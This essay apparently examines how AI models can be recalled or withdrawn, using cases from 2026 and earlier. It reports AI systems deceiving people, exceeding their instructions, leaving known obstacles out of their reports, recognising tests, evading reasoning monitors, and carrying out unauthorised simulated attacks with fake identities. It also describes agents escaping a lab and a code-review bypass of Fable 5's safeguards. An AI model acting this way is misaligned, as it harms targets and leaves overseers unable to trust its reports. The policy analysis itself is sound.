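A recall would be a poor answer to those incidents because it takes a model away from customers but doesn't stop the developer from running it in its own laboratory, where these agents escaped. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission could take the model off the market but couldn't regulate the testing that did the damage.

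### Recalling a companion

In *From bans to recalls* (Brookings, May 2026), Gaia Bernstein proposes shifting the debate about AI companion bots, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners, from banning them to recalling them. Bernstein treats these bots as a threat to public health, especially for children.

For companion chatbots, a recall has an advantage over a ban. Lawmakers who ban these products have to define them first, and a general chatbot can behave like a companion if a lonely user treats it as one. An authority with recall powers can look at what a given product has done to its users and leave harmless products alone. But it acts only after some people have been hurt, and it needs a way to find out about the harm. Companies hold most of the conversations, and a child who has become attached to a chatbot is unlikely to file a complaint.

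The authority would also need to know what repair to ask for. A developer can easily remove a system prompt instruction to keep users talking. But if users are harmed by becoming attached to a chatbot that acts like a friend, the fault is hard to separate from the product, so a recall meant as an alternative to a ban would have the same effect as one.

A recall that covers only children depends on the company knowing which users are children. If it can't tell, it has to withdraw the product from everyone or let some children keep using it. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it had to exclude people by nationality.

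### Fable 5: a recall that ended with a filter

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both versions for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it an unprecedented recall and apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

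The government's letter didn't give details of its concern. Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The model then identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

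Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be cause for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that all developers' safeguards have such gaps, so applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, before bringing the model back, the company trained a new classifier to filter prompts and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The account mentions no change to Fable 5's weights, so the only correction it describes after the recall was made outside the model.

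The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. Mythos 5 had returned on 26 June for a group of US organisations approved by the government. The government relied on controlling who could use Mythos 5 because it was meant to do things that Fable 5 blocked.

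The new filter interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. It argues that the Amazon technique only got past blocks within this margin and never gave access to the dangerous abilities the classifiers guard against.

The filter's benefit is less clear. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of eight models that produced the same demonstration of an attack when Anthropic tested them. So, by Anthropic's own evidence, the fix moved the disputed request from one model that could handle it to another. This supports the company's claim that the danger was small, but also suggests that the filter did more to settle the dispute than to improve safety.

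Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. The government has not published its reasons and may have known of risks it didn't want to describe. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Even so, the episode shows how much depends on the threshold for a recall. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each bypass on four questions:

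- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can already do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two questions but might score high on the third, since a user only had to ask for help with some code. A scheme like this would give an authority better grounds for choosing between a filter and a shutdown than knowing only that a bypass exists. But the companies drafting it sell the products an authority might recall, so a regulator should use their questions and set its own thresholds.

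A structured dialogue like the EU's might have produced the same filter without cutting off anyone's access. But Fable 5 would have kept running during the talks, which would have been wrong if the bypass was as dangerous as the government apparently feared. A law could allow a short emergency suspension that lapses unless the authority publishes its evidence or shows it to a court in confidence. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

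### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before release

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it, so the cancellation was not a recall. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had found it too deceptive and too ready to exceed its instructions.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, the product of pretraining, for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. OpenAI thus chose to correct the model through post-training rather than retrain it on different documents. That choice fits the kind of fault, since nobody has suggested that particular documents made the model deceptive.

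The cancellation covered only one model in its generation. On 26 October, the company published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed three weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation. That is too little time to fully retrain a model this size if OpenAI started after the cancellation, so it probably built the successor on an existing base, perhaps the one from GPT-6.1.

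*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is uncomfortably close to the deception that contributed to GPT-6.1's cancellation. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell from it how much of the original fault the extra work removed.

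Two other findings make the correction harder to check. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. In some tests it was also better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the released model "pretty misaligned". That is one commentator's judgement, but it is hard to argue from the published results that seven weeks of correction solved the problem.

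Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that no company should make this decision alone. A developer that holds back a model loses customers, and its competitors may take advantage of the delay. OpenAI acted against its commercial interest here, just before its annual developer conference. But nobody outside the company could check what standard it had applied, and a rival with the same test results might have released the model.

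Another finding from the same week supports Jackson. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already in service, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. For example, it used fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but the institute was still concerned because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI doesn't appear to have recalled GPT-6 Astra. It is much easier for a company to hold back an unreleased product than to withdraw one from paying customers, which is a good reason to run the strictest tests before release.

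### Gemma and LAION-5B

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it controlled every copy. Google lacked that control over Gemma, an open-weight model. After Senator Blackburn's complaint, Google removed Gemma from its AI Studio website, and it could have closed the API too, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could still run it and get the same kind of fabrication.

The partial withdrawal may still have helped Blackburn, because few people will install a model on their own computer to ask about a senator.

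Cleaning a dataset does not remove the models already trained on it, as the case of LAION-5B shows. LAION, a German non-profit, published the dataset as a list of nearly six billion links to web images, with captions, and developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about a third of them.

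LAION took the dataset offline and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links. Developers who still had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the links that LAION had removed. This kind of recall is workable for a dataset because a developer can remove one entry without affecting the others.

Such a comparison cannot clean a model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, was trained on part of LAION-5B, and Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway, the company that had posted the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, removed it at the end of August 2024. Runway described this as the planned retirement of an old research model. By then people had been downloading it for almost two years, and other users posted copies on the same site.

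Removing the links prevented further harm, since anyone who trains a model on the new list avoids those images. But it did not change a generator that had already been trained on them. Removing that generator from Hugging Face mainly made it harder to find.

### Models in the dark

Many people who download an open-weight model also change it. They fine-tune it for a particular job, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or combine it with other models, and then publish the result for others to change again. Grasshoff and colleagues, at Karlstad University in Sweden, call these descendants "models in the dark". Companies in such a chain typically know only the companies directly before and after them, so nobody has a list of all the original model's descendants.

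Suppose a developer publishes a model that has memorised a woman's phone number. A second company fine-tunes it for customer service, and a third compresses the result and puts it into a shopping app, which then reveals her number. She complains to the company behind the app, the only one she knows about. Even if that company removes the number, it is still in the original model, in the second company's version and in anything else people have built on either of them. If she finds the original developer and it retrains its model, the copy in the app doesn't change.

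The GDPR's duties to pass on an erasure depend on how the developer distributes the model:

| How the developer offers the model | What it must do after erasing data | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| As a service on its own servers | Update its own copy | Correcting the model in the first place |
| To selected companies | Inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19); CNIL also expects it to supply the new version | Sending very large files, and getting recipients to switch |
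| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform others who process the data (Article 17(2)) | It doesn't know who they are |

Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have passed a billion downloads. Many will be repeat downloads by the same users, but Meta would still have to reach a huge number of people, most of whom never gave it their name.

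They also point out that the duty in the last row applies only to erasure, with no equivalent for correction. If an open-weight model falsely describes a man as a murderer, he therefore has a weaker claim to have others notified than a man whose true address it reveals, although the false statement may well harm him more.

One possible remedy is to build an update mechanism into published models, like the one that keeps a phone's software current. File size is a difficulty, since even a fairly small model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common format. Motive is a bigger difficulty, because people install security updates to protect themselves, while an update that removes a stranger's phone number protects only the stranger and may make the model slightly worse. Anyone who controls the weights can also switch the mechanism off.

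Releasing a corrected version of the original model also doesn't repair the models descended from it. The customer service company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version, and the app company would have to wait for that and then compress the result again. If someone has combined several models, it may be unclear which one the number came from. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore suggest that correcting a model further down the chain may sometimes be more effective. A company there often has neither the training data nor the money to retrain, so in practice it would have to install a filter.

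### What a recall can achieve for open weights

When OpenAI delayed its first openly available model in years, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. No developer could comply with a law that ordered it to pull back released weights. Such an order would probably lead to a measure that aims at a recall without achieving one, which the AI Act's definition allows.

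A rule can still require the steps within the developer's power. The developer can stop offering the old version, publish a corrected one with a clear notice of what was wrong, and write to the companies it knows are using the model. It can also ask websites such as Hugging Face to take down the original and the copies they can identify. An exact copy is easy to recognise, because a standard calculation on the file gives the same short code as it does for the original. Changing a single weight changes the code, so altered copies are much harder to find.

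Authorities can do more by acting against the companies that run open-weight models for the public. The app company in the example decides how its chatbot uses personal data, so it will normally have duties under the GDPR. A regulator can order it to block the number or stop using the model, even though someone else trained the model. Most people use AI through products like this and don't run models themselves, so a few dozen such orders could keep the woman's number from most of the people who might otherwise come across it.

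Such orders would not stop a stalker who has a private copy, or someone who uses one to get help with a pathogen. For dangerous knowledge, the developer's decisions about what to leave out of pretraining and whether to publish the weights matter more.

Developers could also release a model in stages, offering it on their own servers for some months before publishing its weights. Complaints about memorised addresses or invented crimes would then arrive while a correction could still reach every user, and the developer could retrain or abandon the model before anyone else had a copy. Researchers and small businesses would have to wait longer for the weights. A few months of use also won't reveal every fault, since even Gemma's fabrication came to light only because it involved a senator's name.

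The Fable 5 case provides the strongest objection to restricting open weights. Companies that had built products on that model lost it overnight because of an order whose reasons they couldn't read. Cornelißen advises project managers in Europe to treat the loss of a model as a risk and to rehearse switching to a second supplier or to a model they host themselves. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from a hasty or political recall, but for the same reason the woman can't get her number out of it. Lawmakers can't give companies that security and also promise her a working recall, so for open weights most of her protection has to come before release.
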